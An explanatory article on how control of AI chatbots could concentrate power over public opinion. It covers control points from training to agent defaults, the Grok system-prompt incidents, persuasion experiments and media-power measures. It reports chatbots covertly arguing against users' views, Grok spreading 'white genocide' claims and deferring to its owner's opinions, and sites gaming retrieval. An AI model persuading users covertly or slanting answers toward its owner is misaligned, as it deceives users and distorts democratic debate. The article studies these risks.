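# Control of AI Communication Systems, Concentrated Power and Public Discourse

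## What is the concern about who controls AI communication?

Conversational AI systems are computer programs that answer questions, write text and carry out tasks in response to ordinary language. They include chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, as well as AI search tools and personal agents that send email or shop for their users. A few companies decide how the most popular systems answer political questions, which sources they draw on and what they refuse to discuss. The concern is that these companies, or governments with leverage over them, could use this control to steer what the public believes, and that democratic debate would suffer.

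### How a system produces an answer

Every such system is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a system into stages. Developers first collect and filter data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model to reduce its errors. After weeks or months, they have a base model, which has broad knowledge but has learned little about how to respond to users. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers, reward the outputs that people prefer and penalise the others, which teaches it what tone to take and what to refuse. Finally, they connect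 the model to a chat window, web access, filters and other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that OpenAI built from GPT-5 and several other models.

When a user types a question, the model usually first receives the operator's standing instructions, called the system prompt, which the user seldom sees. It then receives the earlier conversation, sometimes with stored notes about the user, and the question itself. If the question calls for current facts, the system may also search for outside documents and add passages from them, which engineers call retrieval. The model writes its reply one word or piece of a word at a time, picking each piece according to how probable it is after everything that came before. Because nobody drafts the answer beforehand, a company that wants different answers from its chatbot has to change the training data, the rewards, the instructions or the sources.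 A change at any of these control points can affect millions of conversations at once.

The operator is whoever can decide how the system behaves for its users. ChatGPT's operator is OpenAI, which both trains the models and runs the product. Often there are two levels of operator. For example, a shop may build a customer service chatbot on another company's model. The shop writes the instructions, but the developer has already used post-training to settle much of what the model will and won't do.

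One incident shows why people worry about who operates chatbots. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) begin with this episode in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, and add that a company could be more subtle. A chatbot that slightly favoured some sources or arguments could influence users without their noticing.

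### Public discourse and deliberative democracy

Public discourse is the open exchange of information and argument through which citizens form opinions on common affairs. It happens in newspapers, at meetings, online and over dinner. Deliberative democracy is the view that laws are legitimate when they result from free, equal and reasoned public discussion, and not from voting alone. On this view, a law has less authority if the majority behind it was deceived or never heard the other side than if it weighed the arguments. People who hold this view therefore care who controls AI systems that supply arguments on request, because those systems can affect how a majority forms its opinions.

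### How researchers measure a change of opinion

People's opinions drift for many reasons, so to tell how much a conversation changed them, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain rate their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, randomly assigned them to different conversations, then asked for the rating again. Some talked with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, while a control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic. Because the assignment was random, the groups should be alike on average in everything except the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average opinions afterwards.

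Suppose 2,000 people rate the statement "City buses should be free", and the average is 51 out of 100. Researchers randomly assign 1,000 of them to a chatbot that argues for free buses and the other 1,000 to one that talks about gardening. Afterwards, the first group averages 56 and the gardening group averages 52. The persuasive effect is 4 points, because 1 point of the first group's 5-point rise also occurred in the gardening group.

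Whether 4 points is a large effect depends on how much people's ratings differed to begin with. The standard deviation measures this spread, and is roughly the typical distance between one person's rating and the average. If it is 25 points here, the effect is 4 ÷ 25 = 0.16 standard deviations, which researchers can compare with results from studies that used different scales. Chance also affects the result, because another 2,000 people would have given a slightly different answer. The standard error estimates how much the result would vary between samples, which here is √(25²/1,000 + 25²/1,000), or about 1.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the result, in this case from 1.8 to 6.2. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. If an interval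 includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

The same effect can look large or small depending on the unit. Velez and his co-authors gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use in daily life. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot practised stealth persuasion: it argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally, and without telling the user. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation, at the end, with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds. Velez and colleagues report both effects in three units, with 95% confidence intervals for two of them:

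| Unit | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points in a hypothetical vote | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The percentage points in the bottom row measure something different from those in the bus example. They count people who switched to or from "yes" on a payment of $1,500 a month, whereas Hackenburg and his co-authors report average movement on a scale from 0 to 100. A shift of half a point on a five-point scale can move a fifth of voters from one answer to the other if many of them start near the dividing line. It helps to check which kind of figure each persuasion study reports before comparing them.

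The stealth figure is an average over everyone the researchers assigned to the persuading chatbot, including the 40% who never had a conversation in which basic income came up. That makes it the relevant number for an operator who wants to move a whole population, but a less useful measure of how the argument affects a person who hears it. Effects on opinions may also differ from effects on actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) cites research in other fields where effects on attitudes and behaviour did not match, so the study also measured whether people signed real petitions and gave money.

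### From press owners to chatbots

In 1947 a commission under the educator Robert Hutchins concluded that the freedom of the American press was in danger, mainly from its owners. Presses were cheap when the First Amendment was written, but by the 1940s only one in twelve cities with a daily paper had competing dailies, and three news agencies served nearly all daily circulation. According to Nieman Reports' *1947: Freedom for What?* (1947), the commission found that owners "determine which persons, which facts, which versions of the facts" reach the public. The commission did not want the state to make those choices instead. It asked the press to act as a common carrier of other people's ideas, and warned that government would step in if the press did not make itself accountable.

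Search engines brought a less visible form of selection. In *Shaping the web* (2007, first published in 2000), Introna and Nissenbaum argued that search engines systematically favoured some sites and excluded others, partly by design and partly by accident, and that this was a political matter as well as a technical one. In Epstein and Robertson's experiments for *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (2015), biased rankings shifted the voting preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and the researchers could disguise the bias so that people showed no awareness of it. In one experiment described in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, the 8.6% of participants who recognised the bias shifted further than the rest. The 20% figure does not carry over to an electorate, because it comes from controlled experiments on undecided voters, who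 have no settled view to defend.

On the day of the 2010 congressional election, political scientists working with Facebook placed a reminder to vote in the feeds of tens of millions of users, with pictures of friends who said they had voted. Those users were 0.39% more likely to vote than the control group, which the researchers translated into some 340,000 extra votes, most of them through the influence of friends. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) found a significant increase again in the 2012 presidential election. In The New Republic's *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain considered what would happen if the company's head showed the reminder only to people likely to vote for his candidate. He called this "digital gerrymandering" and observed that the people with most cause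 to complain would never know that a reminder existed. Another fear, that Facebook polarizes users by showing them sources that share their politics, did not hold up in a later field experiment that varied how much users saw from such sources (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*).

Writers on AI safety discussed AI persuasion before chatbots were widely used. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) expected slow progress in AI persuasion, improving defences and a decline in society's collective ability to work out what is true, though "not a massive one". In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) looked more closely at who would gain. They defined AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intends it, and predicted that persuasive power would move towards people with AI expertise, money and data.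 If machines came to hold most of a society's persuasive power, they wrote, people's beliefs might depend on "a very small group of humans" who run those machines. They imagined a companion chatbot that asks its user about a televised debate and then casts doubt on one candidate.

Burtell and Woodside's paper described possibilities and reported no experiments. They thought that tailoring messages to each person would make them much more persuasive, but Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found larger gains from post-training and prompting than from personalization. Those methods raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and 27%, respectively. This hardly weakens the concern about control, because an AI system's operator controls both.

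By 2025 this concern had become part of a wider concern about power. Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, predicted that AI might speed up the concentration of wealth and power until only a façade of democracy remained. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) also lists mass persuasion and concentrated power among the risks, but argues that the same technology can make it easier for citizens to take part and can reveal agreement that partisan language hides.

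### Two claims

People who voice the concern usually make two claims without separating them. The influence claim is that control of conversational AI systems gives an operator far more influence over public opinion than other citizens and organisations can exert. The damage claim is that such influence damages deliberative democracy when few people hold it. Either claim can be true while the other is false. Experiments can do much to settle the influence claim, but the damage claim also depends on what one thinks a democracy owes its citizens.

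AI chatbots can have a large influence on people's views without doing obvious damage. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with six leading models that had no instruction to persuade. About 44% said the conversation had changed their views. Across 65 proposals, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as it had in four earlier deliberative polls, which ask a random sample of citizens for their views, give them balanced briefing material, let them talk in small groups and question competing experts, and then ask again. There was no such pattern among people who had chatted about travel. If chatbots go on working like this, an operator could have great influence and still leave its users roughly where a well-run discussion would have taken them.

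A sceptic might argue, with some reason, against giving that result too much weight. The polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together and the chatbots did not, so the two may work differently even if their effects were in the same direction. The experiment also tested the models as their makers had released them, so it did not show what an owner could make them do.

The influence claim could be false. The one-point shift from eight weeks of stealth persuasion suggests that operators may be unable to covertly persuade many people, because most conversations give them no opportunity. The damage claim would be unaffected, since it concerns what would follow if a few people did hold such influence. The Hutchins Commission also identified a harm that requires no persuasion. It wrote that a dominant press "deprives other voices of a hearing and the public of their contribution".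 If a town's only newspaper never prints the case against a new road, its readers may keep the views they already held, but the town votes without having heard the road's opponents.

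## At which points can someone change what an AI system says?

An operator can change a conversational AI system's answers at six control points: training data, post-training, the system prompt, retrieval, output filters, and the defaults and memory of personal agents. Changes to training data or post-training alter the model and carry over into every product built on it. A system prompt or a filter affects only the product that uses it, but an operator can rewrite one in minutes. People outside the company also have some influence, mostly over training data and retrieval, because both draw on the open web. The speeds and costs in this table are rough estimates.

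| Control point | Who holds it | Speed and cost | Precision | Can outsiders detect a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer; people who publish a lot of text have some influence | Months, very expensive | Low | They can measure a slant but rarely trace it to the data |
| Post-training | The developer | Days or weeks, much cheaper than pre-training | Medium | By repeated testing, though the cause stays hidden |
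| System prompt | The developer and any business that deploys the model | Minutes, almost free | Uneven, with frequent side effects | Often, if the effect is crude or the operator publishes the prompt |
| Retrieval | The operator; owners of web pages compete for selection | Minutes to days, cheap | High on obscure subjects, lower on well-covered ones | Partly: users see the cited sources but not the ones left out |
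| Output filters | The operator | Hours, cheap | Good for blocking a subject, poor for arguing a case | Users see a refusal but seldom the reason |
| Agent defaults and memory | The operator, and the user where settings allow | Minutes, cheap | Potentially high, since they can differ for each user | Very hard, because each user's agent behaves differently |

### Training data and post-training

Developers choose the text that a model learns from, and can add, remove or repeat material. They have to run pre-training again for a thorough change to take effect, so this is the slowest and most expensive control point. It is also imprecise, because a developer who added a thousand articles against immigration to trillions of words could hardly predict how the model would then answer a question about wages. Governments that control their national press can also influence the data by deciding which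 news articles are available to collect.

Elon Musk has asked the public to help choose training material for Grok. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) records that he invited X users to reply to a post with "divisive facts", by which he meant claims that were politically incorrect but true. The invitation and the replies were public, but outsiders cannot see which replies xAI used or what difference they made.

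Post-training gives a developer more direct control, but the model learns the preferences of the people who rate its answers along with the explicit rules. If raters tend to prefer answers on gun control that open with public safety statistics, the model will learn to open that way and may lean in the same direction on related questions the raters never saw. A developer can therefore give a model political leanings without intending to.

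Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, looked for such leanings by asking a range of popular models to describe many politically relevant people in the six official languages of the United Nations, then comparing the moral judgements in the descriptions. The judgements differed between models from different parts of the world, and also when the same model was used in different languages. Chinese models fell into two groups, one focused on China and the other more international.

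Chinese and American models could differ without anyone deciding that they should, because companies in the two countries probably train on different mixtures of languages. Buyl and his co-authors found that American models also differ from one another on progressive values. This is better evidence that developers' choices matter, because American companies draw on much the same English-language web.

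Newer models also differ in how they answer political questions. In June 2026 the Washington Post tested the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek, Grok and Gab's Arya (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). According to AInauten's summary (*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*), GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments once, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave arguments from both sides more than 90% of the time. The Post limited each answer to 30 words, which may have exaggerated the contrast, because a model may drop a second side that it would include in a longer answer. Even so, Gemini usually included both sides within the same limit.

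An AI model does not necessarily reflect its owner's politics. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions* reports that Arya, which Gab markets on Christian and conservative values, often gave left-leaning answers in the Post's test. Grok leaned right more often than the other models but still presented left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones. Both results suggest that training leaves a model with tendencies its owner cannot easily remove. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* concludes that developers cannot entirely eliminate political bias, because of how they train models.

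### The system prompt: the case of Grok

Anyone at a chatbot's operator who can edit the system prompt can change how the chatbot answers its next question. The best-documented example is Grok, which xAI develops and runs on the social network X. Elon Musk controls both xAI and X.

In February 2025, X users discovered that someone at xAI had instructed Grok not to name Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the company blamed "an ex-OpenAI employee that hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and withdrew the instruction.

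At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone edited the prompt of the Grok account that answers questions on X. For several hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about HBO Max's new name, cuts to Medicaid and a baseball player's salary, often after starting on the user's topic. xAI announced that an unauthorised change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in breach of company policy. It did not say who had made the change. Musk often shares similar claims about South Africa, but no evidence shows that he ordered the edit. If he did not, one employee was able to change what Grok told the public without anyone's approval. xAI promised to review edits more strictly, set up a 24-hour monitoring team and publish its system prompts.

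In the summer, the changes followed Musk's own complaints more closely. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and New England Public Media (2025) reported that Grok's answer became low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns. In June a user objected to Grok's statement that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix that too.

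In early July, xAI instructed Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

Within days Grok was also praising Adolf Hitler as an effective leader and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew Grok's permission to be politically incorrect. On 11 July it told Grok not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media, and on 15 July it restored an earlier prompt that permitted politically incorrect answers.

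The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how The New York Times tested the effects of these edits. Reporters used Grok's API, the interface for programmers, to send it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They attached the system prompts xAI had used on different dates, which recreated Grok's earlier behaviour.

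One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to choose "without neutral statistics". With the prompt of 6 July, it answered that data and analysis linked the left to more violent incidents.

By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times article as quoted by FlowingData. If Musk wanted Grok to be more conservative in general, the edits had the opposite effect on those questions.

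One likely reason is that phrases such as "politically incorrect" and "don't trust the media" contain no position on abortion. The model's interpretation of them depends on its training and may vary by subject. The exact proportions are uncertain with only 41 questions, but there are too many leftward answers to dismiss as oddities.

The Times also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version that xAI sold to businesses without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This comparison is the best evidence that the instructions, not just the model's training, produced much of the slant in the version on X.

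Operators can steer an AI system more precisely if they do more work. In 2024 Anthropic located the parts of Claude's network that represented the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified them. The resulting chatbot recommended spending $10 on the bridge toll and wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross it. The effect was not subtle, but it was the one Anthropic had chosen. A system prompt is easier to change, but its effects are harder to predict. 404 Media's *Elon Musk Could 'Drink Piss Better Than Any Human in History'* describes a period when Grok ranked Musk above Jesus as a role model and above Peyton Manning as a quarterback. These answers were presumably too implausible to be what an owner seeking flattery would have wanted.

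#### Grok looks up its owner's opinions

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, sometimes deferred to Musk without any instruction to do so. When the programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and cited his position in its reasoning log. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that other users saw similar searches when they asked about abortion and immigration, but not when they asked about the best type of mango.

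In Grok's system prompt at the time, xAI asked it to find sources representing all sides of a controversy and permitted it to disregard a user's demand for a partisan answer and "pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of methods for auditing ideological bias, reprints a version of the prompt that xAI deployed. Someone who read only this prompt would probably have thought Grok neutral.

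Willison's explanation was that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so treated his opinions as relevant to its own. xAI similarly said that when a user asked what Grok "thought", the model reasoned that it should agree with the company or its owner. When users instead asked whom "one" should support, Grok consulted a wider range of sources and sometimes compared the arguments in a table. xAI added an instruction to answer from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk or the company, and announced that it was also working on a fix to the underlying model. An owner can therefore influence a system without giving an order, if the model has learned who owns it.

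#### How people found out

X users found the February instruction. People noticed the May edit because it produced irrelevant answers, and users could read Grok 4's searches in a log. The Times could run its test because it had xAI's old prompts. In each case the steering was crude or left visible traces. A company that changed a few rewards in post-training to make its model slightly more favourable to one tax policy would leave no such traces. The known episodes therefore show that steering happens, but give little idea of how often.

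Outsiders can improve their chances of noticing a change by asking models the same questions repeatedly. Fortune (2025) reported that during the 2024 US presidential campaign, researchers put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily and collected more than 16 million answers. A record like this can reveal a sudden change that no company announced, but not who made it or why.

#### Grok in 2026

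On 21 October 2026, a research team called Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. Convovo gave the models only the name of each race and told them to pick a single candidate without hedging. Both models could search the web, and each answered three times per race, for a total of 1,437 answers per model.

林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？* ("Does AI have party leanings too?"), used Convovo's published data to calculate how often GPT and Grok chose Democrats, chose Republicans or refused. GPT chose a Democrat or a Republican 1,111 times, and 97% of those choices were Democrats. Grok made 1,038 such choices, and 92% were Republicans. GPT refused in 22% of all its answers and Grok in 26%.

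These figures look much more extreme than the Post's June finding that Grok more often gave left-leaning arguments, but the two tests used different tasks and different versions of Grok. A model that gives mostly left-leaning arguments about policy may still name a Republican when it has to pick a candidate. The results don't establish that xAI moved Grok to the right between June and October, and nothing in the data suggests that OpenAI told its model to prefer Democrats.

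Convovo also ran a version without web search that gave the candidates' names and parties. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. Because the team changed two things at once, it is unclear whether the missing search or the added names caused the refusals. Convovo also wrote no system prompt, yet every request to Grok contained about 1,240 extra tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), which the team could neither see nor remove. They may be instructions or harmless descriptions of tools, and an outside auditor cannot find out which.

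### Retrieval: the operator's sources and everyone else's

Systems that search the web select information several times before they answer. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, tracked this process daily for the 18 days before the November 2026 midterm elections. They asked five models the same simple question about all 35 Senate races and recorded more than 15,750 answers. Each model wrote its own search queries, received a list of pages, read some of them and chose a few to cite.

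The models differed at each step. Claude looked up polls for 30% of its answers and the candidates' positions for 6%, whereas GPT and Gemini rarely looked for polls. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth to the candidates' own sites, which Claude almost never cited. Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources, even when they answered the same question on the same day. Grok cited the New York Times more than any other news outlet, despite Musk's complaints about legacy media. If Grok's preference for Republicans in Convovo's test is typical, a model's sources are a poor guide to the side it will take.

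An operator decides which search tool a system uses, which sites it favours and how many pages it reads. Some operators also produce sources. In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes, with about 885,000 articles. By March 2026 AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times, according to *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026). The study compares how two encyclopedias report that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a restrictive abortion law. Wikipedia records the signing neutrally, while Grokipedia begins by calling DeWine "a longstanding pro-life advocate". A program that classifies political text put the probability that the sentence's author supports conservatives at almost zero for Wikipedia and almost one for Grokipedia. A fact-checker would not catch this slant, because it comes from the decision to include a description that may well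 be accurate.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used four language models, including Grok, to judge the neutrality of articles about members of government. Grokipedia treated most politicians favourably, especially those on the economic right, but was less favourable to those with socially liberal views. Grok too rated Grokipedia's articles as biased. The study acknowledges that language models are imperfect judges of neutrality, but Grok's rating can't be due to a preference for its owner.

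#### One man's website

Outsiders can also influence what a model finds by publishing pages it is likely to retrieve. Ben Torres Ezrick, who had held senior posts at Google, Zoom and the video platform Rumble, used teams of AI agents to compile thousands of candidate profiles for his site, the Ballot Brief. He wanted both chatbots and people to read it.

Washington Post reporters asked chatbots from six companies for a voter's guide for one address in each of about 3,100 US counties. ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75% (Duncan and Schaul, 2026, *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*). Ezrick's records showed more than 680,000 references from Microsoft's AI systems in 30 days.

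The site contained many mistakes. It merged two Californian candidates named Robert Garcia into one, and credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office. Copilot repeated the error about Husted. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, worries more about politics, because Ezrick's last job was as chief marketing officer of Rumble, which Werdmuller calls far-right. His examples are factual errors, though, and none favours a party. The Ballot Brief does show that one person's site can reach a very large number of answers, and someone with a partisan aim could try the same thing.

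Small sites could succeed partly because local races attract little coverage, whereas a page about a presidential race would have to compete with thousands of others. Ballotpedia, an established reference site with a staff of about 90, had also been accidentally blocking ChatGPT because of faulty security settings. Schaul and Duncan (2026) reported in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* that in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT repeated the wrong congressional district from a site whose owner described himself to the Post as "just a guy with a laptop".

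The operator remains the stronger party. Ezrick needed thousands of pages to gain his position in ChatGPT, and he seems to have lost most of it within about a week. After the Post showed OpenAI its results, the Ballot Brief's share of ChatGPT's answers dropped to 4% in a second round of tests. OpenAI had said only that it acts on issues when people raise them. Meanwhile Claude, which had relied on voter guides from established non-profit organisations, began linking to the Ballot Brief often, and Anthropic did not explain why.

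#### Candidates rewrite their pages

Political candidates now edit their web pages to influence chatbots' answers. Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running for Missouri's state legislature, found that chatbots had little information about him, and one recommended his opponent because of her focus on small businesses. After Lloyd published a question-and-answer page about himself, someone asked the chatbot again and it recommended him, according to The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026).

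This is a single anecdote, and chatbots often vary their answers anyway. Caucus AI, a company that studies how chatbots treat politicians, found that new text on Wikipedia reached a chatbot's answer in about 12 minutes.

Consultants already sell this service under the name answer engine optimisation. They mostly advise candidates to improve their own sites and keep Wikipedia up to date, which is much like printing a better leaflet. Less scrupulous publishers can use the same methods. The public-affairs firm Dewey Square found that far-right sites and sites with very low factual standards had made themselves easier for AI tools to read than more accurate outlets had. Unlike an operator, a candidate has to work in the open, where a rival or a journalist can read the page and object to it.

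### Output filters

An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's draft and can block or replace it before the user sees it. Operators often screen the user's question in the same way. Filters work well for keeping a subject out of conversation, but they are poorly suited to persuasion because they can withhold an answer but cannot easily produce an argument.

Operators can quickly switch off a whole category of answers. After the Post reported errors to Amazon, the company paused Alexa's ability to create voter guides. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer a question that the same companies' models answered when Convovo's researchers asked it through the API. Outsiders cannot tell whether a filter, a system prompt or different settings caused those refusals. OpenAI pointed out that tests through the API do not represent what ChatGPT's users see, which is a fair objection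 to many of these audits and applies equally to tests that find no bias.

Refusals can be even-handed. In the Brookings study, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly declined to answer both political quizzes. A filter becomes partisan when it blocks questions about one side's scandals but not the other's. Researchers outside the company can check for this by sending pairs of questions that differ only in the politician's name and comparing how often the system refuses each version.

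### Agents that choose what a user sees

A chatbot usually responds only when prompted, but personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse can act on standing requests. A user might ask once for a news summary every morning and never choose an article again. The agent selects which stories to include and which sources to use. Its operator sets the defaults, and many users never change them.

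In the experiment by Velez and his co-authors, the stealth chatbot often had no opportunity to bring up basic income. An agent that compiles the news does not need to wait for an opening. Its operator could give one subject a little more prominence each day, or leave it out.

Suppose an AI agent picks five news stories a day from 40, and its operator lowers the ranking of reports about data centres. A user who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask another chatbot, but a user who never sees a report of a data centre protest has no reason to ask about it. Each of the five stories may be accurate and fairly written, so checking them would not reveal the lowered ranking.

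Memory allows more precise selection of what an AI agent tells a user. If the agent has stored notes on her job, worries and past votes, its operator could tailor the selection to her alone. The same notes can also help her, for instance by letting the agent mention a change to her bus route to work. Whether the selection helps or manipulates her depends on whose purposes guide it, and she sees only the result.

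Social media feeds already show people material they didn't request, and feeds are beginning to merge with chatbots. *A Code-Level Audit of X* reports Musk's announcement that a "lightweight version of Grok" will replace X's recommendation algorithm. If xAI steered that model as it steered the chatbot in 2025, the change would affect which posts people saw as well as Grok's answers. Researchers can check the written rules in the source code X has released for its recommendation system, but such code does not contain the preferences a language model picks up in training.

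The audits of Grok, GPT and the others all sent the same question many times and compared the answers. This method is not enough for an agent with a memory, because its answers can depend on each user's history. Researchers would have to create test accounts with invented histories, or persuade many real users to hand over records of what their agents showed them and what they left out.

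## How does this power compare with that of press owners, broadcasters and social platforms?

The operator of a popular chatbot probably has less influence over elections now than the owner of a large television network. Many people use chatbots, but few rely on them for news. That may change, and operators can already alter what millions of people read without the cooperation of journalists, which press owners could not do.

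### How many people use each system

OpenAI reports that ChatGPT has an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the European Union, about a third of the EU's population. PPC Land (2026) gives 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Microsoft's Bing. Each company counts its own users, so the comparison is rough.

In the United States, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults in February. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter did so every day. ChatGPT was well ahead of its rivals, and its share had risen from 34% to 44% in a year. The breakdown by age comes from Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026):

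| Chatbot | All US adults who ever use it | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 61% | 19% |
| Gemini | 24% | 30% | 11% |
| Copilot | 17% | 17% | 10% |
| Meta AI | 14% | 14% | 10% |
| Grok | 8% | 9% | 3% |
| Claude | 6% | 10% | 1% |
| Character.ai | 3% | 7% | 1% |

The first column adds up to 116%, but only about half of adults use any chatbot, so the average chatbot user must have used more than two. This affects how much power any one operator has.

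Far fewer people use chatbots for news. Gottfried and colleagues found that only 13% of American adults do. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use across the countries it surveys at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% of people call AI their main source. Press Gazette (2026) reports that the use of chatbots for news is not rising in Britain or the United States. People who get news from chatbots tend to follow the news closely, so they probably have many other sources.

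These figures leave out some political influence, because someone who asks a chatbot whether rent control works may not think of the answer as news. Six in ten American adults also read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, which is more than use chatbots for any purpose. Google may therefore reach more people with AI-written answers than OpenAI does. Google withholds its summaries for some news searches, especially on breaking stories, but the Reuters Institute found that they appear for questions about the background to the news.

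### Who decides inside the companies

Seven companies run the chatbots in the table, and in some of them a few people have the final say. In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, filed to sell shares to the public. Fortune reported that month that public shareholders would have almost no control. A trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single share. They lose that majority only if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the share.

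Because Musk controls both xAI and X, he has final authority over how Grok answers and which posts X's feed promotes. Press owners have combined outlets in the same way. The Murdoch family, for instance, has been the majority owner of both Fox News and the Wall Street Journal.

Founders and owners with voting control appoint executives and set priorities, but employees write the system prompts and carry out post-training. Voting control therefore gives only indirect editorial control. Still, if they want the company's chatbot to take a certain position, shareholders without votes can do little to stop them.

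### Attention share and the power index

Regulators usually measure concentration one market at a time, such as television or the press. In *Media Power* (2018), the Columbia University economist Andrea Prat proposed starting from the individual voter instead. If a voter follows four news sources, each has a quarter of her attention. A source's attention share is the average of these fractions over all voters, counting zero for voters who don't follow it.

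Prat's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, uses an example to show why attention share differs from audience size. Two television channels each reach 10 million people in a country of 20 million. The first channel's viewers have no other source of news, so its attention share is 50%. The second channel's viewers also read newspapers or websites, so its share is only 18.75%. The channels would have equal ratings, but the first could mislead its viewers much more easily.

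Prat then asks how much damage an owner could do in the worst case. He assumes that the owner cares only about getting candidate A elected and ignores profit and reputation. He also assumes that voters take the news at face value and don't abandon a source that becomes biased. In the simplest version, each voter remembers just one news item on election day.

Suppose candidate B is better, and a fraction *q* of honest news items favours B. The owner has attention share *a* and reports only items that favour A. A voter will remember an item in favour of B only if it comes from another outlet, which has probability 1 − *a*, and if that item favours B, which has probability *q*. B's share of the vote is therefore (1 − *a*) × *q*, and A can win as long as this is no more than one half. The highest *q* at which the owner succeeds is 1 / (2(1 − *a*)). With honest reporting, B would have received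 *q* of the vote and A the rest, a lead of 2*q* − 1. The power index is the largest such lead that the owner can overturn:

power index = *a* / (1 − *a*), up to a maximum of 1

At an attention share of 50%, the index reaches 1 and the owner can elect anyone. The next table applies the formula to an invented chatbot. Its last column uses a milder assumption from Prat's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that only some voters are naive and each naive voter follows the advice of one of her sources, picked at random. The operator then controls a share of the vote equal to its attention share times the proportion of naive voters, here 9%.

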